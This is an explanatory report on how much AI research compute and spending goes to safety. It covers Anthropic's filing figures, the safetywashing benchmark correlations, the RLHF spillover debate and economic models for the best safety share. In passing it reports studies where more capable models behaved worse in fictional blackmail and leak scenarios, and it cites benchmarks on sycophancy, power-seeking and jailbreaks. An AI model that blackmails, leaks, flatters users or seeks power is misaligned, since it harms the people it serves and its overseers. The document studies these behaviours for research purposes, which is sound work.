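Research uses only part of a company's compute, so safety's share of the total must be lower than 6%. How much lower depends on how much compute goes to research, and Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. In October 2026, Anthropic submitted a preliminary version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic may still change it.

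Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

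The conversion is a multiplication:

safety's share of all compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of all compute

If research took 65% of the compute, safety took 6% of that, or 3.9% of the total. "Most" could mean anything above half, and safety's share would be 3.0% if research took 50% and 4.5% if it took 75%. At 65%, research would have cost about $5.8 billion for the half-year, including about $350 million for safety.

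This calculation assumes that the week in July was typical of the first half of the year, which had already ended. It also assumes that research compute costs about as much per unit as other compute, because the 6% is a share of compute while the accounts are in dollars. Finally, it assumes that Anthropic defines "research and development" the same way in its accounts and its September estimate. If the two count evaluations or internal use of Claude differently, the answer changes.

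*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* contains a useful illustration of how much depends on definitions. There, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a standard format for companies to disclose their compute. In their made-up example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities. Another 4% goes to safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse, and 7% sits idle. The remaining 21% serves customers, including 2% that also produces training data. If all research with minimal effect on capabilities counts as safety research, the same company could truthfully report any of these shares:

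| Counted as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | Compute in use | 4.3% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest share is almost three times the lowest, even though the company allocates its chips the same way in each case. Much as Anthropic did, Dean and Larsen also count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it helps safety. If another company counted its mixed work as safety, its safety share would look higher than Anthropic's even if both companies did the same research.

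Most companies have not published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, but outsiders can estimate their total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference. Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses rather than what it owns, and the two can differ greatly because some developers rent most of their compute. A safety share based only on a company's own data centres would be far too high if the company did most of its training on rented chips.

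These totals also go out of date quickly. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the filing, Anthropic showed investors revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter. The two figures imply a compute bill of about $9.8 billion for three months, more than for the first half of the year. Part of the increase came from expensive short-term compute, so the amount of computing grew by less than the bill. Still, if research as a whole had doubled since July while safety research stayed the same size, safety research's share would have fallen from 6% to 3%.

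Revenue would be an even less stable total to measure safety spending against. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If safety had taken a constant 4% of compute, spending on safety compute would have fallen from 10 cents per dollar of revenue to about 2 cents. A critic could call that a drop of 80%, even though safety's share of compute hadn't changed and the company had spent more on safety every year.

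### Staff and money

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, and the table gives each category as a share of total expenses. Compute is the largest cost, but people do the research, and they may be divided between capabilities and safety quite differently from compute.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
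| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other) | |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the financial documents they published when they listed their shares. Those for Anthropic are less certain, because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Those projections put revenue at $4.5 billion, close to the $4.6 billion that Anthropic later reported in its filing. The split of compute is harder to check. Epoch AI's figures imply that inference took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, while Anthropic's own estimate for the first half of 2026 is less than a third. Anthropic may have shifted compute towards research, but part of the difference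 could arise because Epoch AI counted the whole cost of earning revenue as inference, and that cost may include other things.

None of these categories separates safety from other work, so the table cannot be used to calculate safety's share of money or staff. It only shows how much that share would depend on staff as well as compute. For example, a company might spend $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the staff budget, it gets $240 million plus $200 million, or 8.8% of research spending. The company could describe its safety share as 6%, 8.8% or 20%, and anyone who knew only the first figure would badly underestimate the number of people working on safety.

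The $350 million estimated above for Anthropic's safety compute is 6% of its research compute spending, but it does not give safety's share of all research spending either, because it excludes salaries. Anthropic's published compute figures can't be used to estimate what safety researchers are paid. Safety's share of compute and salaries together is above 6% if safety gets more than 6% of the salaries, and below 6% if it gets less.

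Staff are also hard to count, because one person may do both kinds of work. An engineer who maintains the software for training models may spend a morning helping the safety team and an afternoon on the next product. Counting everyone who ever works on safety would give a higher share than counting only members of a safety team. Hours would be a better measure than headcount if staff recorded them honestly and the company applied the same rule every year. Even then, an outsider would need to know whether the total included only researchers or also salespeople and lawyers. If 50 people work on safety at a company with 250 researchers and 1,000 employees, they are 20% of its researchers and 5% of its staff.

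Acknowledgements in the conference papers provide indirect evidence about foundation funding. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy for support in 120 of the safety papers and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder, in ten. Philanthropic support for published safety research thus seems to depend heavily on one organisation. However, these counts do not reflect the size of each grant, and they cannot be converted into a share of all spending on AI research because nobody has a matching count for the other papers' funding.

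The compute estimate is therefore the most informative recent figure on the split inside a frontier company, though it covers one company for one week. Public accounts of staff and money provide only examples like those above.

### Checking a published share

Before using any safety share, a reader should look for four things:

- **Numerator:** What counts as safety? Check whether it includes governance research, classifiers that protect a product, and work that also improves capabilities. If mixed work counts, ask for the share without it.
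- **Denominator:** Is the total made up of papers, projects, people, money or compute, and does it cover only research or the whole company? For compute, check whether the total includes rented and idle chips and how the company compared chips of different speeds. Two shares with different denominators need converting before anyone compares them.
- **Period:** When does the measurement begin and end, and was a large training run or a product launch under way? A share from a single week needs repeating before it can support a claim about a year. For a trend, check that the definitions stayed the same throughout.
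- **Labeller:** Who decided which work was safety, and what did they look at? A language model that reads titles makes different mistakes from a company that labels its own projects, and the company also has a reputation to protect. Ask whether anyone independent checked a random sample of the labels.

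## Telling safety research from capability research

A company that has promised 10% of its research compute to safety can keep that promise by relabeling work it already does. Suppose it uses 4% for interpretability and safety tests, and 7% for training its chatbot to give answers that users rate highly. If it starts counting the chatbot training as alignment research, its safety share rises from 4% to 11%. This may not be dishonest, since many researchers would classify the training that way too.

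*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Companies do this to look responsible and researchers do it to win grants. Some work is also called safety research only because a safety team produced it, and would be considered ordinary capability research if other people had written the same paper. To check whether work is safety research, an outsider needs a test that doesn't depend on who did it or what they hoped to achieve.

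### Measuring the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test in 2022 for whether a method counts as safety progress. They were worried that work done for safety would also improve capabilities, an effect they call a capabilities externality. Under their test, a researcher measures how much a method improves a safety metric, such as resistance to attacks, and how much it changes general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The method counts as safety progress only if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

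In an example with invented numbers, a model scores 60 on a general test and 50 on a safety test. Among ordinary models, each extra point on the general test comes with one extra point on the safety test. Method A trains the model to resist a kind of attack, and method B trains it for longer on better data.

| | General score | Safety score | Safety score expected at that general score | Gain beyond the trend |
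|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| With method A | 60 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| With method B | 72 | 62 | 62 | 0 |

Method B produces the higher safety score, but any ordinary model that scored 72 on the general test would have done equally well. Only method A improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, but dividing one score by the other would be misleading here because test scores have no natural zero. It is better to compare a method with the trend among ordinary models. The ratio rises from 0.83 for the original model to 0.86 with method B, which would make B seem to help.

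Safety and capabilities can also move in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it, makes image classifiers harder to attack but less accurate on normal images. It clearly passes the test, but it requires much more computation during training, and most deployed image classifiers don't use it.

Some spillover won't show up in any score. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a project that built text adventure games to test whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. That code could help anyone working with language models, but testing the agents' morals and skill at the games would not have revealed this benefit. The change probably made little difference, because other tools already did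 much the same.

### The *Safetywashing* study

The balance test needs a safety metric that measures something other than capability. Ren and colleagues checked in three steps whether popular safety benchmarks do this.

First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and on a range of safety benchmarks. They rescaled the scores on each capability benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.

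Second, they combined the 12 results into one capability score per model. If z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, the score is

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

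Third, they adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% if the order is reversed. If two rankings of five models match except that two neighbours swap places, it is 90%.

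The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. About half the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
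|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions; used in research on overseeing AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
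| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether it holds. The weapons knowledge result is unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology too.

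Even two measures of the same property can give different answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions on which a model has confidence c and is right with frequency p, the Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

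The Brier score has two terms. The first measures calibration, and the second mostly rewards accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a much better score because lower is better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for an error measure based only on the first term.

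A high correlation does not prove that everyone who improves a benchmark is doing capability research. Somebody could train a model to avoid common misconceptions without making it better at anything else, and that would pass the balance test. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the creators of the bias benchmark BBQ included a set of unambiguous questions only for comparison. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind has still used them as a safety metric.

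The correlations can also help safety researchers choose what to work on. If a safety property improves as models grow, the problem may go away without special effort, and researchers can turn to problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy.

### What later studies found

These percentages describe chat models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. They were also uncertain at the time. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 69%, using the usual approximation. Benchmarks at 35% and 45% might not really differ, even though the 40% threshold separates them.

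In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. They measured capability with only two tests, so this is not a full replication. One of the tests was GPQA, which its creators had hoped would support research on overseeing AI. Using it to measure capability fits the 2024 finding that it is really a capability benchmark.

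The safety benchmark R-Judge tests how well a model can judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. When Wang and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with scores on MMLU, a capability test, was 71%. When they counted only the safe records, it was 16%. The choice of models also mattered. For the first nine models they tried, the correlation on safe records alone was 85%.

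They also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. Among 40 models, the correlation was only −16%, though the difference could be due to chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks, found preliminary signs in several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. So there is some evidence that greater capability can make models less safe, but no reliable estimate of how much.

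This is a problem for any funding rule based on the correlation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set threshold. An applicant who could choose the metric and the models would have a good chance of getting under it, so the fund would have to fix both in advance and use many more than nine models.

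A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. Ranking models by the number of letters in their names would probably give a low correlation too. Wang and colleagues found a more realistic example in R-Judge, where a program that calls every record unsafe gets a main score of 0.69. The program outscores five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

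*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how incompetence can look like safety. It tests eight phone-operating agents in 700 risky situations, such as a payment screen that appears when the user has only asked for a song, and scores each response as safe, unsafe or useless. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but it took the safe one in just 19.0% and did nothing useful in the rest. A more capable version might do much more harm. Across the eight agents, general skill had a 91% correlation with doing anything relevant, but only a 24% correlation with choosing safely when they did act relevantly. Eight agents are too few to trust the second figure, but the method is good because it separates good judgement from an inability to act.

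### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety idea that became a standard product method. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. His team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. OpenAI later used the method for its text-davinci-003 model and for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

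In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends work on RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed to try before they could make progress on harder problems, such as how to train a model when people cannot tell whether its answers are good. Some proposed solutions to that problem, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same methods. Christiano also thinks that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that safety researchers are too small a part of the field to speed it up much by accident.

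A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because it was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The commenter added that this success had brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT's success owed more to its convenient interface and to people not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well.

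The disagreement shrank to a matter of weeks when they compared their guesses. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that this was possible and guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The commenter thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to between three and ten.

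They still disagreed about whether a simpler method would have worked as well as RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test. Christiano considered the improvement modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the data or other parts of the training. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and apparently had not been trained with RLHF, though the claim about its training was based on an outsider's guess.

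RLHF probably spilled over into capabilities, since it made a very popular product better. Whether developing it was a mistake also depends on how much later safety work gained from having RLHF early, which neither side tried to estimate in weeks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika note that training a model on people's preferences about tasks, as RLHF can do, can amount to making it more intelligent, because people prefer intelligent models. The high correlation between MT-Bench scores and general capabilities supports this. Christiano also does not count all RLHF research as alignment research, and asks for an argument that a given project addresses an important failure. Raising a chatbot's ratings would not meet that standard, but getting correct answers from a model on questions its human raters cannot check might, although that work would probably also improve capabilities somewhat.

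Research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves could also advance capabilities, as RLHF did. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, expects these techniques both to catch misbehaviour and to produce better training data. He cites a paper in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless.

### Has interpretability sped up capability research?

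Understanding how a network works may help engineers improve it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses two examples, H3 and Hyena, which are alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. The creators of both drew on research into induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier pattern in a text and copy what came next. The Hyena paper says the work "would not have been possible" without such research.

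An acknowledgement like that is good evidence of influence but little evidence of how large the influence was. The post's own author doubted that the two designs would bring advanced AI much closer, because they seemed unlikely to replace the best existing ones. One commenter argued that the H3 paper should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

More recent work uses interpretability in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports "initial success" in using what happens inside a model to decide which steps to reward during reinforcement learning. In *Intentional design* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire sets out its plan to guide what models learn throughout training. Goodfire also published work in February 2026 on using a model's internal features as rewards to reduce hallucinations, or made-up answers.

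Fewer hallucinations would make a model both safer and more useful, so whether work on reducing them counts as safety or capability research depends on how the method works. A model that learns to admit when it doesn't know something becomes more honest without gaining knowledge. If it learns to get more answers right, that is mostly a capability gain. A test that counts only wrong answers could not distinguish these changes, because both lower the count.

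Other interpretability research builds models to be understandable from the start. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, reports that these models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Such work would contribute little to capabilities, but companies also have little reason to adopt it.

Interpretability has therefore helped some capability research, and the link has become more direct as companies use interpretability in training. None of these examples shows how much faster capabilities advanced as a result. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* praises the field but argues that its benefits come with a trade-off, which may be a reason to keep some results private. When setting a budget, it makes sense to classify each interpretability project separately, since a study of how models hide their goals and a search for better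 training rewards could both be called interpretability.

### Objections to sorting research this way

Some people think the distinction is confused. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, points out that a programmer who writes a chess program intends it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with that intention. The post adds that AI debate, a proposed safety technique, also made image classification more accurate in an early experiment. A reply defends the distinction by using "alignment" only for methods that will still work once AI is far more capable than people. This definition is clearer, but nobody can yet test whether a method meets it.

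Research that raises both safety and capabilities can be worth doing, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* encourages researchers to look for such projects. Companies will use the results, whereas a method like adversarial training may improve the balance between safety and capabilities but go unused because it reduces accuracy too much. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test can miss this advantage because it measures a method's effect on a model, not how many companies will adopt it. But companies already have a commercial reason to fund work that improves their products, so a mixed project may deserve funding without deserving money set aside for safety. How much the spillover should change the best division of compute is a separate calculation.

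Ngo doubts that anyone can classify research reliably by its effects, because important discoveries often turn out to matter for things their discoverers never considered. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. He suggests looking at the research itself. Most AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research should look for the worst things a model might do, or try to understand its thinking as well as its behaviour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly says that when a model passes 99.9% of a test, the 0.1% it failed is more informative for a claim about safety.

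Ngo's criteria are useful for theoretical work, which has no model to test before and after, but they are easier to game than measurements because almost any project can describe its aim as preventing rare failures. Ngo also points out that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance on a narrow task. Counting everyone who does this work as a capabilities researcher makes the safety share look too small.

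Whether a project is labeled safety or capability research can depend on whether it is judged by its intent, its effect or its later use. RLHF began with a safety motive, made models both better behaved and more useful, and ended up in commercial products. The forum user TW123 suspects that arguments about the label are often really about whether someone is a good person to do the research. That may matter to a donor choosing whom to trust, but whoever keeps a budget needs to record what the money paid for.

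A technique can work exactly as its inventors intended and still be used later for harm. *Position* (2026) warns that governments or companies could use alignment methods for censorship, since a technique for stopping a model from explaining how to make a bomb could also stop it from discussing a protest. The paper does not call for an end to alignment research, because badly aligned models also do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) asks that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its technique would help malicious users. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further and argues that researchers cannot know whether their work will help without considering who will receive it and how they will use it.

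### Classifying a project

This procedure is for a company, funder or auditor that has to classify a project in a budget as either safety or capability research. It works best if someone outside the project team applies it.

1. **Name the failure.** Describe the project without the words "safety" and "alignment", and say which harmful failure it would make less likely and how. If it only adapts existing models to a particular job, count it under applications. Count work on laws and institutions under governance.
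2. **Fix the tests in advance.** Choose the safety metrics, the capability tests and the models before seeing any results. Check that a model could not get a good safety score by refusing everything or by being incompetent.
3. **Compare with the trend.** Test the model with and without the method, and compare any safety gain with what ordinary models of the same capability achieve. Skip this step for theoretical work, and for evaluations that only measure a model.
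4. **Look for spillover outside the scores.** Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to name a way in which their own project could speed up capabilities. They also ask whether it improves things like reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether it makes systems safer only by making them more capable. Include any software and data that other teams could use.
5. **Ask who else would pay.** If the product team would fund the same project even if nobody cared about safety, count it as capability research.
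6. **Write down the label and the reasons.** If the work later finds a different use, add a note with the date and leave the old figures alone. Otherwise nobody will be able to compare one year with the next.

Some projects will still mix safety and capability research, and the company should list them separately so that it can report its safety share both with and without them.

A company can sometimes split the cost by asking what it would have done anyway. Suppose a $10 million project trains a model to be more accurate and to report its own mistakes, and the product team would have spent $7 million on accuracy alone. Then $3 million is for safety. The product team has to give its figure before it knows how the company will use it, because a company trying to reach a safety target would want that figure to be low. If nobody can make a credible estimate, the whole $10 million should stay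 in the mixed line.

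## Setting the size of the safety share

After deciding what counts as safety research, a company or funder has to decide how much of it to do. Economists' standard rule for dividing a fixed budget is that one more dollar should do equal good in every use. They call the good done by that dollar its marginal return. Researchers tend to start with the most promising projects, so each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. If the marginal return is higher in safety than in capabilities, moving money from capabilities to safety does more good and gradually brings the two returns together.

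### A worked example

An invented example shows how to get a number from the rule. Let s be safety's share of a research budget. Suppose safety research does a√s of good and capability research does b√(1 − s). Then a is the good done by spending the whole budget on safety, and b is the good done by spending it all on capabilities. Because of the square roots, doing twice the good takes four times the money.

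The marginal returns are a/(2√s) for safety and b/(2√(1 − s)) for capabilities. They are equal when

s = a²/(a² + b²)

If b is 2a, the best share is 20%. At a share of 6%, the marginal return is 2.04a in safety and 1.03a in capabilities, so moving money into safety raises the total return. At 20% both are 1.12a, and moving more would lower it.

The formula also gives the ratio of b to a at which a particular share is best. A share of one third is best if b is about 1.41a, and an equal split is best if b equals a. Anthropic's estimated share, 6% of its research compute, would be best if b were about 4a. People who defend a particular share rarely mention this ratio, but it's a useful test of whether they believe their own number.

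The best share depends on how fast returns diminish, so the table gives it for three kinds of returns. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and a and b are the weights on the two uses. If the good done is proportional to spending to the power of 0.75, each doubling of spending increases it by 68%.

| Size of b | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Power of 0.75 |
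|---|---|---|---|
| b = a | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| b = 1.41a | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| b = 2a | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| b = 4a | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Two people who agree that b is 2a could therefore recommend safety shares of 33% and 6%. The example also adds the good from safety to the good from capabilities, although capabilities may be worth little if they lead to a catastrophe. If the total were a√s multiplied by b√(1 − s), the best share would be one half for any a and b.

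The best safety share also depends on whether the formula counts benefits to society or only to the company doing the research. Suppose b is 2a for society, but the company gets only a third of the benefit of its safety research because the rest goes to rivals and the public. Then b is 6a for the company, and its best share is 2.7%, compared with 20% for society.

### One third, or half

The best-known proposal, published by two groups of researchers in October 2023, is to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety. A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*) asked leading developers to commit at least that share of their AI research and development spending to safety. It also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in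 at least the same proportion.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a similar request of large technology companies and public funders in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), but the third they asked for also covers ethical use. They argue that more computing power will not solve the main safety problems, that few people have worked on many of them, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Bengio also told Reuters that AI was advancing "much faster than the precautions taken" (Mukherjee, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*).

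These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well. The paper gives no calculation for the one-third figure, and the only source it cites for the figure is a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. It also describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but if the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much as capabilities.

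*Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. In the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, Hinton suggested that governments encourage companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI might take control. He said that 99 very smart people were trying to improve AI for every one trying to stop it from taking over. That is an argument against a ratio of 99 to one, but it doesn't show that one to one is better than, say, four to one.

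Hinton has since changed his number. In June 2024 he wanted companies to use 20% to 30% of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He later said "like a third" in a CBS News interview, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. In the summary of his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to the US Senate, Bengio called for investment on the scale of the space programme but gave no percentage. All these figures are informed judgements that nobody derived from estimates of what safety spending achieves.

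No frontier company appears to have set its safety share at one third or at parity with capabilities. CBS News asked the AI companies that Hinton criticised how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then comes closest. Anthropic would have to increase the share of research compute it devotes to safety more than fivefold to reach a third.

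### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate what share of national income should go towards reducing the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. He assumes that people will develop such AI anyway.

US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, people should be willing to pay roughly 5% of GDP a year to remove it. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

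But that is only what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. In Jones's model, spending a share s of GDP every year for T years leaves a risk of

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. The model includes no value for future generations.

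Jones then applies the equal-marginal-return rule to consumption and safety. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%. The full baseline model gives 15.8% of GDP a year. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, the average was 8.1%. About 65% of the simulations gave at least 1% of GDP and 33% gave zero, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

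These results, from a March 2025 draft, look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The problem seems to be that the equation compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. Counting every year's cost would divide the equation's right-hand side by T and reduce the 1.8% to 0.18%.

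A result from computer security points the same way. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. In Jones's baseline the expected loss is $100,000 per person, so spending should not exceed about $37,000. (The 37% is a share of the expected loss and lends no support to spending a third of a research budget on safety.)

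The next table compares Jones's answers with the ones his model gives when it counts every year's cost.

| Case | Jones's share of GDP | Share with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0% |
| $15 million per life | 20.2% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 5% |
| 5% risk | not given | 8.3% |
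| 10% risk | not given | 15.8% |

With the other baseline values, spending is now worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the next decade is that high, his conclusion still holds, and a purely selfish society should spend several percent of its income on reducing the risk.

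Even at a 1% risk, spending nothing is probably wrong, because the model uses a pessimistic estimate of what the first dollars achieve. In the model, spending 1% of one year's GDP, about $290 billion for the United States, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If that money removed 10% of it, each person would pay $850 for a benefit worth $5,000. The most important number is therefore how much the cheapest and best projects can achieve, which nobody has measured.

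In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner use a different model and find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year in exchange for AI that is certain to be safe, even at an estimated risk of around 1%. Like Jones's $100,000, this figure is the value of a guarantee, which no research programme can offer.

None of these figures is a share of research spending. One percent of US GDP is about 15 times Anthropic's annual research and development spending, judging by the first half of 2026. Jones's model is better suited to assessing whether society as a whole spends enough than to dividing one company's budget.

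### Should the share rise as society gets richer?

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones studied technologies that save or threaten lives. He found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case a richer society should put more of its effort into safety, even if that slows growth.

A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while death takes away everything. Suppose a year of life with consumption c is worth 5 − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises that value only from 4 to 4.5, but it cuts the value of an extra unit of consumption to a quarter of what it was. People would therefore give up 18 units of consumption for a year of life, instead of 4. Measured in years of their own consumption, which has doubled, the value of a year of life rises from 4 to 9.

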